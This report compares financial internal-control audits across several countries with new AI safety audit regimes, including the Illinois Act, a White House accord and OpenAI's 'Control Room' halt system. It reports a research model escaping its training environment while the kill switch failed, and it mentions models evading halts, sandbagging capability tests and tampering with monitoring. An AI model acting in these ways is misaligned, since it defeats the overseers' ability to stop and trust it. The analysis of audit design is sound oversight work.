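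The council revised the standards in April 2023, and the new version applies to fiscal years from April 2024. *財務報告に係る内部統制の評価と監査についての基準等の改訂について* (齊藤 (Saito) et al., 2023), an article by five FSA officials, explains the changes. Managers should not apply the two-thirds figure or the list of three accounts mechanically, and should reconsider locations they have long left out. Their report should explain how they chose what to assess and whether they have fixed last year's weaknesses. If managers called their controls ineffective, the auditor's opinion should now mention it, so that readers don't see a clean opinion that omits the problem. The council's members disagreed sharply about deleting the two-thirds figure, so it remains in a note.

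The Japan Foreign Trade Council (日本貿易会, 2023), a trade association, doubted that any of this would reduce corrections. About a third of the business lies outside the assessed area, so if 20–30% of the weaknesses were also there, weaknesses were turning up at much the same rate inside and outside it. The council therefore argued that widening the assessment would achieve little.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out weaknesses that the assessments caught in time, and sales are a crude measure of where weaknesses ought to be. If the association is right, though, the problem is worse than it concluded. Managers had assessed the areas where most of the weaknesses behind the corrections lay, and auditors had approved those assessments, so better choices about what to assess would not solve the problem.

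According to Saito and colleagues, the council left several harder questions for later, including whether auditors should give a direct opinion on the controls, whether they should check corrected reports (at present nobody has to), and whether penalties should be heavier.

The regime remains in force. In July 2026, the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (日本公認会計士協会, 2026) published draft changes to its guidance on control audits, which would apply to fiscal years from April 2027. A collection of inspection findings published the same month (FSA, 2026) still included control audits in which nobody had examined whether the assessed area was adequate. Some of those audits may predate the revision.

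### South Korea, China and India

South Korea has moved toward the American model. Its auditors at first only reviewed management's report, mostly by asking questions and looking for inconsistencies. A 2018 amendment replaced the review with an audit, starting with the largest companies in 2019.

In China, a company evaluates all its internal controls, but the auditor gives an opinion only on those over financial reporting. If the auditor happens to notice a serious weakness in other controls, the auditor must describe it in the audit report. China extended the audit requirement to the remaining listed companies, starting with their 2024 annual reports.

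India covers the widest range of companies, because its rule is part of general company law and applies to many companies with no listed shares. The auditor must state whether the company has adequate controls over its financial statements and whether those controls work. Directors of listed companies make a broader statement, which also covers the efficient conduct of the business and the protection of its assets.

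### Canada relies on signatures

Canadian regulators proposed a control audit like the American one but dropped the idea in 2006. Since December 2008, the chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify that they have evaluated the company's ICFR, and the company publishes their conclusions. No auditor has to audit or review the result. Small companies on the venture exchange file a simpler certificate that doesn't cover ICFR.

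This is roughly the position of an American company exempt from attestation, except that in Canada it applies to large companies too. The American research on what an auditor adds is therefore relevant. But many of Canada's largest companies also list their shares in New York and come under Section 404, so a simple comparison of large companies in the two countries would partly compare one set of audited controls with another.

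### The United Kingdom asks the board

British reform began with the collapse of Carillion, a construction company, in January 2018. The government considered new legislation, but the Centre for Public Interest Audit's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) reports that this has become less likely. The change came through the Corporate Governance Code instead. Companies in the two main listing categories must follow the Code's provisions or explain why they have not, according to PwC's *Provision 29*, so a board can legally decline to make the declaration.

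Provision 29 applies to fiscal years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. The board must declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, describe any that were not, and say what it is doing about them. Material controls include operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so the declaration covers more than ICFR. The Code lets the board decide which controls are material, so the declaration would cover controls over the safety of Calder's drills if the board considered them material.

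The first declarations will appear in 2027. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* says boards should also report on control problems that became public during the year. The FRC's November 2025 review of governance reporting, cited in *Provision 29*, a guide from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, found that only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail about what their review of controls had covered or who had carried it out.

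The auditor does not have to test the controls behind the declaration. FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the auditor reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. Even a significant deficiency in the same area does not necessarily contradict a board's statement that its controls are effective, and the auditor has to judge whether it does.

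British auditors will soon have to say more in public, though. Standards that FRC (2026) announced in June require auditors of companies that follow the Code to describe how the controls affected the audit and disclose any very serious deficiencies they found. The FRC first proposed a "highly material" threshold but replaced it with a list of considerations after objections, according to CPIA. The rules apply to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to ICAEW's *Revised auditor reporting standards*, so a company that reports on a calendar year will publish one declaration before its auditor has to report this way.

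In one respect this is stricter than the American treatment of exempt companies, whose auditors report serious flaws only in private. But a British auditor reports only what an ordinary audit turns up, and often has no reason to test the controls. The ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, warns that readers may misunderstand the new requirements. An investor could easily mistake an auditor's silence for a clean opinion on the controls.

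### The European Union asks for a description

Under the EU's Accounting Directive, a listed company must describe the main features of its internal control and risk management systems for financial reporting. Neither managers nor directors have to say whether the systems work. The auditor checks that the description is consistent with the accounts and with what the auditor learned during the audit, so a company could pass by accurately describing poor controls.

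Individual countries can ask for more. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, Germany passed a law in 2021 that requires listed companies to maintain appropriate and effective control and risk management systems. Like the 1977 US law, it requires companies to have good controls but not to publish an assessment of them.

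## What must auditors of AI developers check under current laws and pledges?

In 2026, an Illinois law and a White House agreement extended the idea of a control audit from financial accounts to AI safety. Both call for an outsider to examine how companies control the dangers of the frontier models they train, which are the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The Illinois audits become compulsory in 2028. The White House agreement is voluntary, but its six signatories have promised to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. A bill in Congress would add federal audits and government-licensed verifiers.

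### Who needs an audit in Illinois?

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

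The audit rule applies to a developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. This covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

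From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for treating a model as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and the risks of using models inside the company. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

The yearly audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor's report must include:

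- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest
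- the lead auditor's signature

### An example of an Illinois audit

Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework to finish testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it. The developer then releases a model four days before the tests end. The auditor compares the test records with the release date, finds the deviation, and has to decide whether it is material. To assess the internal controls, the auditor might also ask whether the developer's head of safety knew the tests were unfinished, and whether she could have stopped the release.

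An auditor would find it harder to object to a bad framework. If Larkfield set its danger threshold so high that no model could reach it, it could still follow its framework perfectly. The auditor could criticize the threshold when assessing internal controls, but would have no outside standard to measure it against. Larkfield only has to describe how it takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

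Larkfield also has a reason to promise less. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and a published audit report could give the state attorney general the evidence. Companies objected to the SEC's 1979 proposal on similar grounds. Larkfield can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it had weakened its testing promise in April, the May release might not have been a deviation.

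The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor who reports substantial compliance is therefore partly vouching for what the developer has told the public about the dangers of its models, which is much harder than checking a release date. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor would check whether Larkfield followed its own incident response procedures but would not have to check whether it met the state's deadline.

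### Access, conflicts and publication

The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could protect dangerous information, but they could also leave little in the auditor's file for anyone who wants to check the audit from it, as PCAOB inspectors do.

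Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the Act does not define "financial interest" and has no list of banned services like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it does not clearly stop a firm from designing Larkfield's safeguards and then auditing them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify the redactions. Regulators can request access to the report, but the Act allows redactions to the version they see too. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by regulators from freedom-of-information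 requests, so the drafters seem to have expected regulators to obtain some.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so it is unclear when the first reports will appear. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor should judge compliance on a single date, as in a control audit, or over the whole year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted when the bill passed that the 2028 start left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary auditing expertise.

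### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The two-page document creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

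The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. **Internal controls** monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
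4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three groups and oversees repairs.

These four layers look a lot like the division of work under Section 404. But a control audit leads to a published opinion, and Mascellino's description of the layers includes no duty to publish.

The auditor's task is also narrower. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the third commitment, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". Read literally, that covers whether a control operates but not whether it is well designed. Suppose Larkfield checks every Monday that its test computers are cut off from the internet. An auditor could confirm that the check happens every week, even though a model that gained access on Tuesday could go unnoticed for six days. AS 2201 would require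 the auditor to test the design as well. The example is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

### The first deadlines

The Accord had no dates. On December 3, the signatories agreed on some with a White House task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the SEC when it exempted low-revenue companies from attestation in 2020. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

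| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| **December 31, 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hire an external auditor |
| **December 31, 2026** | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **January 31, 2027** | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

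The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to use. The standards are internal, so Google's may differ from Meta's. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline before an auditor has tested any of its controls.

The White House statement is also imprecise about the auditor's role. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes a promise to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is the first layer's job, and the auditor should check whether others do it properly. A financial auditor that took over part of a company's controls would lose its independence. The wording may just be careless, but a company could use it to justify hiring a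 firm to run safety tests and calling that firm its auditor.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Assessment firms have complained that the Accord does not say what auditors must check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigor. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favorable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and outside review of assessors' work.

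Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so strict entry requirements would probably help it compete with cheaper rivals. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second commentary calling for rules, acknowledges this kind of benefit. Its summary argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut.

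Their commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the particular rules they propose, but the gap they describe is real. Anthropic, which buys assessments, has made a similar point about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published before the Accord, acknowledged that there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work.

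The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had defined independence in more detail 11 days before the Accord. Under it, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator must keep editorial control and be open about its methods, findings and the access it received.

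Anthropic has said the most about how it will carry out the auditor pledge. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Under its own standard for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally.

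The Accenture arrangement shows why the definition matters. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, and Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture could pass Anthropic's test because it is a large company with many other clients, but fail the forum's test if it does enough other business with Anthropic.

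People also disagree about what kind of expertise an auditor needs. Desai thinks AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. The American Institute of CPAs and a partner, AIUC, now offer a combination of the two, which pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of controls over matters such as data security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

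### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, is a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, with text dated July 2026. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so if this one has not passed by January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two tiers, based on the previous 36 months:

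| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developer** | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| **Very large developer** | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an assessment by a licensed verifier |

The lower tier would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A start-up that spent $4 billion in three years and had $100 million in revenue would need the federal audit, but its revenue would be too low to require the Illinois one.

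The compliance audit is close to the Illinois version. The licensed verifiers would have the more ambitious task of judging whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, these are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Verifiers could easily disagree about that. Suppose one of them thinks a model will save 100 lives a year through better medicine and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives a year, so the model passes. Another verifier, who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 50, expects 200 deaths a year and fails it. Financial auditors also struggle to agree on likelihoods, even though they have far more past errors to learn from.

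To get a license, a verifier would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff. The department could reject an inadequate plan and would have to revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. This is harsher than PCAOB inspection, because PCAOB inspectors mostly judge the auditor's evidence, not the outcome. The rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, including some too small to matter.

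### How do they compare with Section 404?

| | Section 404 | Illinois Act | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria** | Almost always the COSO framework | The Act's requirements and the developer's own framework | The company's own intentions and internal standards | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimums. For very large developers, also whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
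| **Severity scale** | Deficiency, significant deficiency, material weakness | "Material deviations", undefined | None | Mentions a "failure, deficiency, or material weakness", but its list of definitions includes none of them |
| **Auditor standards** | AS 2201 | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", not named | None yet | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments |
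| **Inspector of the auditors** | PCAOB | None | None | Commerce Department licenses and oversees verifiers |

The Illinois Act uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards," which in American accounting refers to a particular set of rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules contain no method for testing whether a model's safeguards work, so the phrase is less definite than it sounds. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If those standards are ready by 2028, Illinois auditors could adopt them as best practice.

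The word "material" has a similar problem, because auditors under the Illinois Act can't judge it by what would matter to a reasonable investor or start from a percentage of profit, as financial auditors do. Larkfield might deviate greatly from the Act by publishing a report two months late, with little effect on anyone's safety. Skipping one test for biological weapons might matter a great deal, even if it is a small departure from a long framework.

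Illinois can punish a developer that never hires an auditor, but the Act contains no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job. Nobody licenses these auditors or has a duty to inspect their work. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead, but only if the state agency found the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

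## What can AI safety audits take from the Sarbanes-Oxley record?

Auditors of AI developers will soon have to test safety controls without a standard that tells them how. Financial auditors have had one since 2004, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) openly borrows from their experience. It compares a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, to a company's accounts, and the developer's safety and security measures to the company's internal controls. Some parts of this comparison work much better than others.

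### Four levels of assurance

A control audit aims for a single level of confidence, reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI developers, so that readers of a report can tell how hard the auditor looked:

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
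| **2. Moderate** | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **3. High** | Several years | Everything, including the model itself | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

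They recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second level for the most advanced developers in the near term. The third level looks very difficult today, and the fourth looks infeasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits, though they accept that some other industries would not call such light work an audit.

At the two lower levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but mostly assumes the company is not lying. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, and would gain from more demand for audits, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits miss, which makes the proposal more credible.

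### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

Testing design and operation separately should carry over well, because almost any procedure that a company claims to follow can be tested this way. One example is the system OpenAI announced in November 2026 for stopping models during research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts output if it goes down itself.

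*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI monitors and stops training jobs. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. Temporarily stored permissions delay the stop, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

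An auditor could check the design by following one job from launch to halt, and asking:

- Can any job get output without asking for permission?
- Who can order a halt, and who can cancel one?
- What keeps running? Refusing further output may not stop a program that the model has already started on another computer.
- Can engineers bypass the system? When Control Room fails, every job it covers stops, so staff with a deadline may want a way around it.

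The auditor should also ask when the 35 seconds begin, because timing only the halt leaves out any delay before it. On September 20, an OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Even if a 35-second halt had begun right after the acknowledgement, the model could have kept running for up to 18 minutes before the halt started.

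To test whether halts work in practice, the auditor could compare the time of each real halt order with the time of the job's last output, and could also order surprise halts of harmless jobs. By the formula financial auditors use, 25 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that fewer than about 9% of halts fail. That may be good enough for rebate approvals, but not for stopping a dangerous model. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 230 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,302.

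Software can run thousands of test halts with little effort, whereas someone has to read each rebate claim. But halting a harmless job doesn't show that the same control would stop a dangerous model, which might try to avoid the halt. The auditor would therefore also need experts to attack the system, much as companies hire people to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of testing to be central to audits of security and misuse.

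### Grading a failed halt

Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, installs a similar system, and its auditor orders 230 test halts. The output stops in time in 229 of them. The other job runs for another 20 minutes because a researcher launched it with an old script that never checks for permission. Every job launched with that script would escape the halt, even though the test failure rate was only 0.4%.

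Under Section 404, the auditor grades a flaw by what could have happened. This rule should carry over too. The test job was harmless, so the auditor has to consider what a dangerous model could have done in those 20 minutes, and whether another control would have stopped it:

| What a job launched with the old script can reach | Other safeguards | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Only an isolated computer | The auditor has tested the isolation thoroughly, and it works | Deficiency |
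| An isolated computer with a known gap in its network filter | Tested alarm that cuts the connection within seconds | Significant deficiency |
| The internet | A person might notice | Material weakness |

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's failure in September would probably have counted as a material weakness, even though the model only contacted a chatbot. A person stopped the run, which was a compensating control, but took two and a half hours to do so.

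The accounting definition of a material weakness also requires a "reasonable possibility" of a material error, which lets auditors disregard remote ones. AI safety audits should change this requirement so that the more harm a flaw could cause, the less likely that harm has to be for the flaw to receive the worst grade. Investors might tolerate a 1% yearly chance that a company misstates its profit, but few people would tolerate the same chance of an accident that killed more than 50 people, even if an accountant would call it remote.

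### Looking at the whole company

A control auditor starts with the accounts of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to take an equally broad view. They warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part of a developer correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. A developer's public model may have good safeguards while staff use a version with fewer restrictions. Its public service may be secure while thieves can easily reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Two components may also be safe separately but dangerous together.

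Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI is extending it to other research and has separate arrangements for its public services, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Even a perfect record of halting research jobs would therefore show little about the models customers use.

A ledger helps financial auditors find what is missing, because its totals have to agree with the published accounts. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a record of how it used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues consider such records technically difficult to produce. In a cheaper audit, the auditor would probably have to accept the company's figures without checking them.

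### Who should do the testing?

AI safety audits should also adopt the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on auditing one's own work. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm had a strong reason to keep its client happy and was checking work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management.

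Brundage and colleagues would separate audits from consulting and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they audit. This is difficult because many experts on frontier models own such shares or recently worked for a developer. They suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor if a long ban on them would exclude too many experts.

Limiting an auditor's dependence on one client may be harder still. Other fields often cap a client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but there are only a few frontier developers to audit. Sarbanes-Oxley is not a good model here, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026.

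Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers also set up audit teams that report directly to the board. They see advantages in having an employee lead the team and bring in outside specialists, because the employee could examine the most sensitive material and the specialists would add expertise and some independence.

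Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is not independent enough to convince outsiders. But an outside auditor could use some of the internal auditors' tests, as in a control audit. For instance, Larkfield's internal team could run test halts every night, and its outside auditor could repeat some of them without warning.

### There is no COSO framework for AI safety

When Congress passed Section 404, the COSO framework for internal control had existed for ten years. Brundage and colleagues find no criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". Criteria can vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's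 older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

The SEC requires a control framework to be free from bias and to permit reasonably consistent measurements. A developer that writes its own framework will have difficulty meeting either test. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target with no human guidance beyond a general goal. Development could resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

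Safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed one of its own red lines, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). An auditor checking this would have to decide which attacks are new and which targets are well defended, and OpenAI can revise its definitions.

Regulators may not need to wait for better criteria before requiring AI safety audits. Few companies relied on the COSO framework before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the new requirement gave them a reason to adopt it. Something similar may happen with AI, since OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. But if audits start early, AI auditors, who have even less to build on, may use crude rules and over-test, as financial auditors did under AS 2.

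The gap in criteria is smaller for governance. COSO's principles about authority, competence and reporting flaws apply to an AI developer with little change, and Gomez and colleagues note that auditors have established methods for this work. COSO has no standard for how reliably a model must refuse to help make a weapon. An auditor could start with governance now, but a developer with an excellent safety committee could still release a dangerous model.

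### Too few disasters to check the auditors against

Researchers still disagree about whether control audits make accounts more reliable, even with thousands of restatements to study, and they will have far fewer AI catastrophes to judge safety audits by.

Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and good audits would halve that risk. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, without audits and 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%, with them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the audits had worked, and measuring their effect from catastrophe rates would take more catastrophes than anyone should accept.

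Brundage and colleagues point out that near misses are often early warnings of serious failures. Researchers could check whether developers with clean audit reports later have fewer incidents like the one in September. But a developer that monitors its models closely will discover more incidents, so a low count could mean good controls or poor monitoring.

A more direct test would be to plant a flaw like Larkfield's old script and see how many audit teams find it. Several teams could separately grade the same flaw. These tests would measure whether auditors find flaws and grade them consistently, but not whether fixing those flaws prevents disasters.

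### Opinions that go out of date

A control opinion that covers only the last day of the fiscal year is tolerable partly because a company can correct an error in its accounts. If a model gave someone instructions for a weapon in September, a working safeguard on December 31 would not undo the harm. An AI safety opinion should therefore cover the whole period, including failures that the developer has since fixed.

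The opinion may also age faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly report could be three models behind by the time the next one arrived. They divide audits into three layers:

- **The model:** its dangerous abilities and how well it refuses harmful requests. These findings go out of date fastest.
- **The surrounding systems:** access controls, monitoring and incident response. These findings last longer.
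- **Governance:** who can approve a release or stop one. These findings last longest.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use software to monitor the settings that change most often. The proposal resembles the benchmarking of automated controls in a control audit. But the researchers acknowledge that people have not agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

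Continuous monitoring could also compromise the auditor's independence. If Larkfield began to rely on its auditor to notice dangerous behavior, the auditor would become one of the safeguards it was auditing. As in a control audit, Larkfield should have to show that it would have noticed the behavior without its auditor.

### The case against copying the model

Cost was the main complaint about Section 404, but it is a weaker objection to AI safety audits. The Illinois law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of revenue. However, Brundage and colleagues give their estimates with "very high uncertainty", and the SEC's first forecast of Section 404 costs was far too low. In the 2005 survey of finance chiefs, extra audit fees were only about 30% of the first-year cost. If the same were true for AI, a $1 million audit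 would bring total costs to about $3.4 million, which a large developer could still afford.

A shortage of experts may limit AI safety audits more than cost does. Gomez and colleagues warn that model-level audits need scarce safety specialists and can delay releases. If auditors hire people who would otherwise have built better safeguards, the audits could make models less safe.

Box-ticking is a more serious danger. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may learn to satisfy audit criteria without becoming safer, and they cite PCAOB inspectors' concerns about overly procedural financial audits. An auditor can time a halt to the second, but can't as easily judge whether staff will order one when it would interrupt a valuable training run. Financial auditors have similar trouble judging managers' reviews. Larkfield could spend months cutting its halt time from 35 seconds to five while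 its staff still took 18 minutes to respond to an alert.

A clean report could also give false comfort. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Most companies that restated their accounts had not warned investors of weak controls. AI auditors also face the problem that a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. Officials who trusted a clean report might examine the developer less closely, as bank examiners seem to have done when auditors attested to banks' controls.

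Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level of assurance, its scope and anything the auditor left out. That would help careful readers, but a developer's customers may remember only that the developer passed. A report that described each failed test and how the developer responded would be harder to misread than a one-word verdict.

The best argument for applying Sarbanes-Oxley-style audits to AI safety is that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss, as Bedard and Graham found in control audits. There are early signs of the same benefit in AI, where Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. Both findings are good reasons to let outsiders test the safeguards, though neither shows that audits prevent disasters.
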